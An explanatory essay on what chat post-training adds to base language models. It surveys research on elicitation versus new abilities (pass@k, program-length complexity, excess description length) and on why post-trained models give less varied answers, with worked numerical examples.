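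Even recent base models can fail when the prompt uses a chat template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its prompts contained the chat format's special tokens. A base model may have learned what a conversation looks like in plain text without being trained on those tokens.

A base model that answers questions does not necessarily write as an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the internal direction that represents the Assistant in two chat models and added it to the activations of their base models. The base models then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people, so an AI identity seems to come mostly from post-training.

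Šekrst's counts of training text support this. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a pretraining collection of the kind used for OLMo 2, and 2,664 times per billion in the model's SFT data. The base model could write a chatbot character that denies having feelings. But when completing "As an AI language model, I don't have", it gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 and "access" 0.96, in line with what people usually say they don't have. After SFT on about 0.65 billion tokens, the probability of "feelings" rose to 0.25.

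## Does chat training add abilities, or make existing ones likely?

A base model can answer many questions well if it gets a suitable prompt or a few words from a small chat model, which suggests that it already has the abilities its chat version displays. The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. Their main evidence was that fine-tuning on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples, was enough to make a base model follow instructions well. A thousand examples can't contain much chemistry or history, so a model that answers questions about those subjects afterwards must have learned them earlier.

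Raghavendra and colleagues objected to the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2024 because scores on many tasks keep rising with far more fine-tuning data. They reasoned that if a model already had an ability, a few examples should bring it to its best score. Lambert made a similar argument in 2025. But the hypothesis never specified what score a few examples should produce, and a small dataset may be enough for decent answers but far too little for the best possible ones.

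### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the target score part of the definition. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length, the definition becomes

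C(T, δ | θ) = min {length(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ}

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. If a short program can do this using the pretrained weights, the weights must supply most of what is needed. The hypothesis is then that pretrained weights make short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

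No general method can find the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and some contained a small set of extra weights to add to the model. They used the model to compress the text, so a token with probability p took −log₂ p bits. A worked solution of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, would take 200 bits, or 25 bytes.

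The three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K before any adaptation. A 545-byte program raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and a program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For Olmo 3 7B, a 499-byte program raised a standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

Reaching a base model's best score could take much more. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its maximum on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on the instruction-following test IFEval. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, kept improving on GSM8K until about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the space needed to store all its weights at 16 bits each. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for either model.

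Both models' post-training data included the training problems for these two benchmarks, which could explain part of the drop. Besides shortening the programs, post-training raised the best GSM8K score found for SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8%. Either post-training added some ability, or the search missed better programs for the base model.

The definition also helps answer an older objection. In 2025, Chen and colleagues argued that fine-tuning for reasoning isn't superficial, because retraining only a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into logits, wasn't enough for good scores on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that this method gives long, weak programs. Its failure shows that the last layer is a poor place to make the change, while much smaller changes elsewhere work well.

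However, program length doesn't measure how much computation the program does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess by playing against itself, without any human games. A program containing the rules of chess and the training method would be fairly short, but the skill comes from the long computation, not from pretrained weights. So a short program is good evidence of an existing ability only if it does little computation. A 545-byte program that prompts a model or briefly fine-tunes it meets this condition, but a long reinforcement learning run might not.

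### What counts as a new ability?

The word "new" can describe three quite different situations:

- **Sampled rarely.** The base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Training raises this to 80%.
- **Representable but never sampled.** The base model can carry out every step of a solution, but the whole sequence is so improbable that nobody would see it in a billion attempts.
- **Not representable before.** The weights don't support the necessary computation, so neither a prompt nor a small change to the weights produces correct answers to fresh problems.

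The last category must refer to a general skill, not a particular text, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Even a model with no mathematical ability would eventually print a correct proof by luck.

Small gains in reliability at each step can make a long task achievable when the base model would almost never complete it. Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.9, and training raises this to 0.99. The chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 61%. For a 200-step task, it rises from less than one in a billion to 13%. The base model could already do each step, but in practice nobody could have obtained the completed 200-step task by sampling from it. Experiments on short problems can easily miss this effect.

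### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Researchers who study reinforcement learning often look for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an invented example, training raises a model's success rate on an easy problem from 30% to 80% but lowers its success rate on a hard problem from 2% to 0.1%.

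| Attempts | Base, easy | Base, hard | Base, average | Trained, easy | Trained, hard | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 80% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 64% | 100% | 1.6% | 51% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 23% | 61% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt but much worse with 256. If training had instead raised the per-attempt success rate on the hard problem to 10%, pass@1 would have risen even more, and pass@256 would have stayed at almost 100% because it could hardly go higher.

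Training can fail to improve a model's performance on a hard problem if the base model rarely solves it. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct answer 72% of the time. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so it has no correct answer to reinforce in these cases. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights and can make the correct approach to the hard problem even less likely.

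Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. They also reported that pass@1 rose during training but pass@256 fell.

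At large k, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge. Coding tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, gave the same overall result.

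Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach, and that the base model sets the limit. By contrast, SFT on solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The evidence is good for the training runs they tested but weaker for a general limit on reinforcement learning. Most of their mathematics models were trained only on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets, and they called for larger runs and for training over many turns of interaction. Leading companies now put so much compute into post-training that we can't infer from small public runs in 2025 what their systems have or haven't learned.

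For someone who gets one answer and can't check it, the difference between a 2% and an 80% chance of a correct answer matters more than whether the ability was elicited or learned. Pass@256 is useful only when something, such as a proof checker or a set of code tests, can identify the correct attempt.

### Moves that the model almost never chose

Two replies to Yue and colleagues came out in the same year. Yuan and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found that on some problems a model made no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded, while on others it never learned. If progress can come that suddenly, a flat curve in a short run is weak evidence of what a longer run would do.

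Chess allows a more detailed test, since a position has a limited number of legal moves and researchers can estimate the probability of each. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning written entirely in chess moves, and afterward used reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct move at each step. The models earned a reward only for a complete solution.

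On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the SFT model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favored, again more often on hard puzzles. These changes help explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Spending compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same amount on reinforcement learning.

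Shen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the distribution over moves, as a lower temperature would, without changing their order. This fitted the average trend, but the amount of sharpening varied widely between positions, and sharpening can't explain a correct move becoming more likely than moves that had ranked above it. Still, most of these discoveries may belong in the "sampled rarely" category, since a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts.

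The models also got better at proposing and choosing moves without learning to search much deeper, and they still struggled with solutions that required looking more than five moves ahead. Their gains from reinforcement learning depended heavily on pretraining. At a high level of reinforcement learning compute, pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the models' final pass@1 scores almost perfectly (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.99). Shen and colleagues found a similar relationship in a language model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematics. Yet as total compute grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning grew too, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million weights. Strong pretraining and long reinforcement learning therefore seem to complement each other.

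### Partial credit and random rewards

Clay and colleagues used partial credit for both their film quotation and a problem from AIME 2025 that asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. When a judge model also gave credit for five intermediate results, the success rate reached 92.2%, and Qwen combined steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution.

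Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behavior, beyond what pass@k would reveal. The result does show how much a better reward can help, but a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so it could already produce the correct answer. A better test is the version of the model they first trained to avoid the correct answer, which failed all 128 attempts. Training with partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6, so it learned some of the intermediate steps, but it still never reached the answer.

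In their other experiment, Clay and colleagues used random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics. Earlier research had found that random rewards could still improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models, and the experiment reproduced this result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 mathematics prompts. They argue that random rewards mostly reinforce the responses a model already samples most often, which raises accuracy if those responses tend to be correct.

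The same treatment lowered the GSM8K score of the SFT version of Olmo 3 from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only about 2 or 3 points. When the prompts covered many subjects, random rewards made both families' predictions more uncertain, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared. A higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself show that a model learned anything from the reward. The experiment doesn't show that meaningful rewards work the same way, and the partial-credit result suggests they don't.

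### How much information did the training supply?

Two models can perform equally badly before fine-tuning although one has the relevant ability and the other lacks it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate these cases by how much a model has to absorb from its training data. They add up how much worse the model does on each new example than it will do once training is over:

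EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on fresh examples)

Suppose two models start out guessing on four-choice questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end up at 0.2 bits. If one reaches 0.2 bits after five examples, its excess description length (EDL) is 5 × 1.8, or 9 bits. If the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its loss averages 0.9 bits above the final value, and its EDL is 900 bits. The second model absorbed 100 times as much information from the data, although both models have the same starting and final scores.

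A low total doesn't prove that the ability was already there. A simple rule takes little information to teach, and a model may need a few examples just to learn the answer format. Donoway and colleagues use simplified models to discuss both complications. A low total is the strongest evidence of an existing ability when the task is clearly complex, because a few bits couldn't specify a method for solving it.

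In experiments with several model families, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. Teaching an ability the model lacked took orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured the same thing by the number of weights trained. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, or at most 200 bytes at 16 bits per weight, closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

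Other results show that fine-tuning can teach new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues, in which small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch. But they also cite Guo and colleagues, who found in the same year that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. The two findings are compatible if teaching a new ability is possible but takes a lot of training. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to create more opportunities for such teaching.

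The size of the base model matters too. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on only 29 solutions from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-weight versions gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out solutions improved. A small model may imitate the form of long reasoning without the skills that make it useful, so a large model may need only a little prompting to show an ability that a small one has to be taught.

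### Information that doesn't reach the answer

So far, an ability has meant getting the answer right. But a model can also fail to use information that it represents internally, and training can make this failure more or less likely. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six open base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock compared their answers with those of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states.

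The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Many models rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Laubrock measured this with d′, the distance between the two groups in the models' answers, in standard deviations. It is 0 when the answers don't distinguish the groups and negative when they rate human texts as more AI-like. A general tendency to say "human" doesn't affect it. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. For a model that started at 0, such a drop would reduce its chance of rating an AI text as more AI-like than a human one from 50% to about 41%.

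Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also had trouble with this task. In a pilot study, neither labeled more than 14% of its own messages as AI-written. The probes did separate the texts, but so did classifiers that only counted short word sequences. The clues were therefore in the wording, and the probes' success doesn't mean that the models "knew" the answer. A probe shows that a model's internal states preserve such clues, but the probe needs labeled examples to learn which ones matter.

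Several base models answered badly on statements with a negation, such as "Paris is not in Germany", and their post-trained versions answered much better. On an ordinary test, this improvement would look like a new ability to handle negation. But probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, so the base models already represented whether the statements were true.

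To find where the change happened, Laubrock copied internal states between versions of the same model. In the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, performance on the authorship task fell during SFT. From the middle layers onwards, the change transferred between versions when the copied states came from the question that followed the text, but not when they came from the text itself. In earlier layers, the states of the text sometimes contributed, and they did so strongly for negated statements in one of four models. Post-training thus mainly changed how the models used the text to answer the question, although some of that change began early in the network.

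Post-training also changed how much the models adjusted their answers when the prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Base models adjusted too little, and most post-trained models adjusted too much.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model improved on the newspaper and textbook texts, but it ranked the chat messages in reverse. A probe trained on the base model's states for news texts made the same error on the chats. Training on the labels had taught the model to use clues it already represented, and those clues produced a reversed ranking on chat messages.

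## Why do chat models give less varied answers?

The training that makes good answers more likely also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, an effect researchers call diversity collapse. Someone who wants one correct answer may never notice it. It matters more to a programmer who samples many attempts hoping one passes the tests, or to a writer who asks for twenty story ideas and gets the same idea reworded each time.

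### How researchers measure variety

Most measurements start with sentence embeddings. A separate neural network turns each response into a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in space, and responses with similar meanings get similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. A common measure of variety is

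distance = 1 − average cosine over all pairs of responses to the prompt

Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time, three comparing it to a river and one to a thief. Suppose also that the river metaphors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one another and 0.7 with the thief metaphor. Three of the six pairs then score 0.9 and three score 0.7, so the average similarity is 0.8 and the average distance is 0.2. Four river metaphors would have an average distance of 0.1.

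A distance of 0.2 is hard to interpret, so researchers also calculate an effective number of distinct responses. They can label each response with its idea and take the exponential of the entropy of the ideas' shares. For shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.56 and the effective number is 1.75. The Vendi score needs no labels. To calculate it, researchers arrange the cosines in a square table, divide them by the number of responses, and take the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much the responses spread in each independent direction. Four identical responses score 1 and four unrelated ones score 4. The metaphors in the example score 1.73. Four river metaphors would score 1.42 rather than 1, because small differences in wording raise the score a little.

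### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of responses from 13 versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

All the versions start from the same base model but are trained in three different ways. The Think models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, using SFT examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

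The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance, as a share of the base model's distance.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Sets of 16 responses had an average Vendi score of about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for each finished model. The wording did not become more uniform. On story prompts, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of that rise may be because the base model repeated itself more.

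The 38% loss for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62%. The second round of fine-tuning therefore restored some variety, and DPO then removed about the same amount.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but most of them improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K math problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories about as good as the base model's. One exception was a version trained longer on code. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval programming problems rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its responses to those problems were slightly more varied overall than the base model's.

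Written reasoning might itself lead a model to the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started the Think models' responses with an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered without reasoning first. They conclude that this did not restore variety, and that the loss is in the weights rather than the format. They measured variety only in the final answers, so their results don't show whether the reasoning varied.

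Their figures support this conclusion for 12 of the 15 tasks, but not for the three summarisation tasks. On the 12, the finished Think model averaged 39% of the base model's variety with reasoning and 38% without. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance was 0.161 with reasoning and 0.323 without, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries written without reasoning were also much worse. The judge preferred them to a reference summary 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so much of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries.

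### Other chat models, and the similarity between them

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu sampled several answers to each question and grouped those that shared enough word pairs. The base model's answers all fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for the chat model. By Liu's measure, post-training reduced the variety of answers by a factor of 2.6.

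The effect was much smaller in some other chat models. All the answers to a question fell into one group for 5.5% of questions with Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% with Mistral 7B and 0.5% with a Tülu 3 model. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. In Liu's main test, on 790 questions, all ten answers fell into one group 40% of the time when they were grouped by word pairs and 79% of the time when they were grouped by embeddings.

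Which training stage reduces variety the most seems to depend on the training recipe. Liu attributes the collapse in variety mainly to DPO. In one family of models based on Mistral, the single-group rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But in Olmo 3 Think, nearly all of the loss of variety occurred during SFT, and Yang and colleagues found that both stages reduced variety in OLMo 2.

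Chat models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity among the model's responses was above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical sentences.

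The four metaphors in the earlier example have an average cosine of 0.8, even though they contain two different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined what such numbers mean. They had a language model label the main idea of each response from the original study. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median cosine of 0.70, and 20% of them scored above 0.8. When the researchers instead grouped the responses by their embeddings, the figures were 0.72 and 32%.

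Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, which have similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2. Much of the similarity they found therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and at a similar length. But pairs of responses in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains.

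The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups in a plot of the response embeddings, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 responses from the original project and found that 90% mentioned a river and 3% involved weaving. Most responses therefore used the same idea, and the many alternatives were each rare.

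But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected most submissions came from language models.

Jiang and colleagues do not establish why different models converge, but they suggest that shared data sources or training on other models' output may be reasons. Post-training probably contributes too, since the fourteen models' metaphors about time, described earlier, were much more varied without chat templates.

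### Narrow examples, sharp rewards and a taste for the familiar

Narrow SFT data is one likely cause, since a student model learns to imitate its teachers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether SFT also narrows a model when the examples are varied. They measured the collision probability C, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For the ideas in the four metaphors, C is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, and its inverse, 1.6, is another measure of the effective number of responses.

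Researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models typically repeated an answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. The researchers also tested the models on programming problems, measuring variety by how similar two programs were. Some models started out less varied than human programmers and others more varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved both groups towards the human level.

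Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close to its data can't be far off in variety:

|C(model) − C(data)| ≤ √KL(data‖model)

If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. But the bound is of little use for long responses. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, which gives a bound of 1.41, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

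These results suggest that SFT makes a model's answers as varied as the examples it trains on. Olmo 3 fits this explanation, since variety rose when the Instruct model's SFT drew on more sources. But the new examples also left out written reasoning and covered additional tasks, which may have contributed to the rise. Both lines of training ended with about the same variety, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determines when variety falls rather than how far.

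Training a model to maximize reward can narrow its answers further. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that with a weak KL penalty, the distribution that best satisfies the training objective puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where many solutions lead to the same answer and earn the same reward.

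Training on rewards doesn't always cause a large loss of variety, and in the RL-Zero models the loss varied with the type of reward. The model trained to follow format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while one trained to pass code tests kept 88%. A format check doesn't restrict what a response says, but a code test rejects any program that doesn't work.

The ratings that people give may also favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and represent it as an extra term in the reward:

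r(y) = r_true(y) + α log P_ref(y)

Here r_true is the response's actual quality, P_ref is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

P*(y) ∝ P_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The bias raises γ from 1 to a higher value, which makes the more likely of two equally good responses even more likely relative to the other. Suppose that three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. If γ is 3, their probabilities at the optimum are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, the same as when sampling whole jokes from the reference model at a temperature of one third.

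To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether the response that was more probable under a base model also had a higher helpfulness rating. The more probable response did tend to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

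But two equally correct responses can differ in quality. Clear writing may be both easier to predict and more helpful, so part of α could reflect good judgment by the raters.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the bias depends on the per-token average, γ for a 100-token response is 1 + α/(100β). With α = 0.57, γ is 1.06 at β = 0.1, which would hardly matter, and 6.7 at β = 0.001, which would cause severe collapse.

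Typicality bias also can't directly explain the largest loss in Olmo 3, because the Think model lost 62% of its variety before any preference training. The bias may have had an indirect effect if human preferences shaped the teacher models.

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

Variety can fall because training removes bad answers. If a base model gives one right answer and fifteen different wrong ones, removing the wrong ones will lower every measure of variety described here. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that such quality control explains much of the loss, and that a chat model's longer answer often combines points that a base model would spread over several answers.

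Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 484 questions that allow more than one good answer. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's. They sampled five base answers for each chat answer, and GPT-4 judged how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content also appeared in the chat answer. Base answers whose content was missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful.

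Each answer from the base model usually took one side of a controversial question, with some saying yes and others no, while each answer from the chat model usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one response covers the range of reasonable views.

The evidence comes from a small model released in 2023, and five samples per question will miss useful answers that the base model rarely gives. Longer answers don't explain all of the similarity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were a quarter as long as the Llama 2 chat model's, yet they shared even more words with one another.

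Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control explanation on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They compared the drop in embedding distance among all responses with the drop among correct ones:

share of genuine narrowing = drop among correct responses / drop among all responses

By one estimate, genuine narrowing accounted for 83% of the drop in variety on the instruction-following test IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short Python problems), and less than 10% on HumanEval.

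The averages in the paper's tables imply higher shares for some of these tasks. On MBPP, the base model's distance was 0.291 among all responses and 0.196 among correct ones, compared with 0.089 and 0.064 for the Think model. The drops are 0.202 and 0.132, and dividing the second by the first gives a genuine share of 65%. The same calculation gives 62% for the Instruct model on MBPP, and 95% and 91% for the two models on IFEval.

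All these shares are rough, because the distance among correct responses can be measured only for prompts with at least two correct responses. A weaker model has fewer such prompts, and they are probably the easier ones. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the low share there is based on very few problems.

Removing errors therefore explains part of the loss of variety, and perhaps nearly all of it on HumanEval. But on the other five tasks, correct answers also became more alike, which removing errors can't explain.

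This narrowing can make repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, a majority vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, partly because it was already at 93%. An algebra test is a fairer comparison because an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. Voting added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's score and 7 to the Think model's. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were also about twice as varied. Voting works best when the wrong answers are scattered, so the variety in correct solutions may indicate more independent attempts rather than directly cause the larger gain.

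Embedding distance can't show whether one long answer now covers what several answers used to cover. Sixteen balanced essays on a controversy will have similar embeddings even if each covers every major view, so the measure will show a loss of variety even though a reader may not have missed any of those views. However, Karouzos and colleagues found that response length didn't explain which models were less varied.

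The argument is also weak for fiction, because one story can't contain the other stories a model might have written. The judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the Vendi score for 16 stories from the same prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

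## Can the lost variety be recovered?

Different sampling or prompting might recover the missing answers if post-training only made them unlikely. If the model can no longer produce them, only different weights will help.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature, but this flattens the distribution without regard to quality. Suppose that a chat model has three possible answers to a prompt:

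| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good answer | 0.989 | 0.883 | 0.760 |
| Nonsense | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.164 |
| Rare good answer | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.076 |

Raising the temperature makes the rare good answer much more likely, but the nonsense is still more likely, because temperature never changes how the candidates rank by probability. If the rare answer had started at one in a million, a temperature of 2 would raise it only to about 0.09%.

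A real vocabulary also contains far more bad options than good ones. If that probability of 0.010 were split among 1,000 nonsense tokens, a temperature of 2 would raise their combined probability to about three quarters, and the rare good answer would still be below 1%.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found this pattern in real models. They forced a model to continue from each of many candidate tokens, let it finish the text, and had a judge model rate the result. Acceptable tokens were mixed with unacceptable ones far down the ranking. The usual filters keep only the top-ranked tokens, so they either drop good ones or let bad ones in.

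The researchers then restricted only the first two tokens of each response to tokens that had passed the test. The average embedding distance between responses reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter and 0.25 without a filter, though results varied widely between trials. The good alternatives were still in the distribution, but rank alone couldn't identify them. Variety can be easier to recover in simple tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name a random US state, it ranked the valid tokens first, so a filter set to keep the right number of tokens recovered full variety without errors.

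Varying the start of a response may help more than adding randomness throughout it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a method that starts separate attempts from eight of the model's most likely first tokens. With many attempts per problem, this method found correct answers to more problems than raising the temperature did.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of the loss of variety to typicality bias, propose a prompt called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that, in creative writing, this method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request.

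A model that gives one joke a probability of 0.9 will tell it in about nine of ten separate conversations. When it writes a list of jokes, the earlier ones are part of the context, and lists rarely repeat an item, so the model moves on to jokes it would otherwise seldom tell. Asking for a probability with each joke may help further, because the expected response is then a mix of common and unusual jokes. But the model writes these probabilities as ordinary text, so they may not match its output distribution.

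The benefit of verbalized sampling may come more from asking for a list of answers than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct answers after the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. When each request was in the system message, coverage was 76.3% for the plain request and 77.6% for the one that asked for probabilities.

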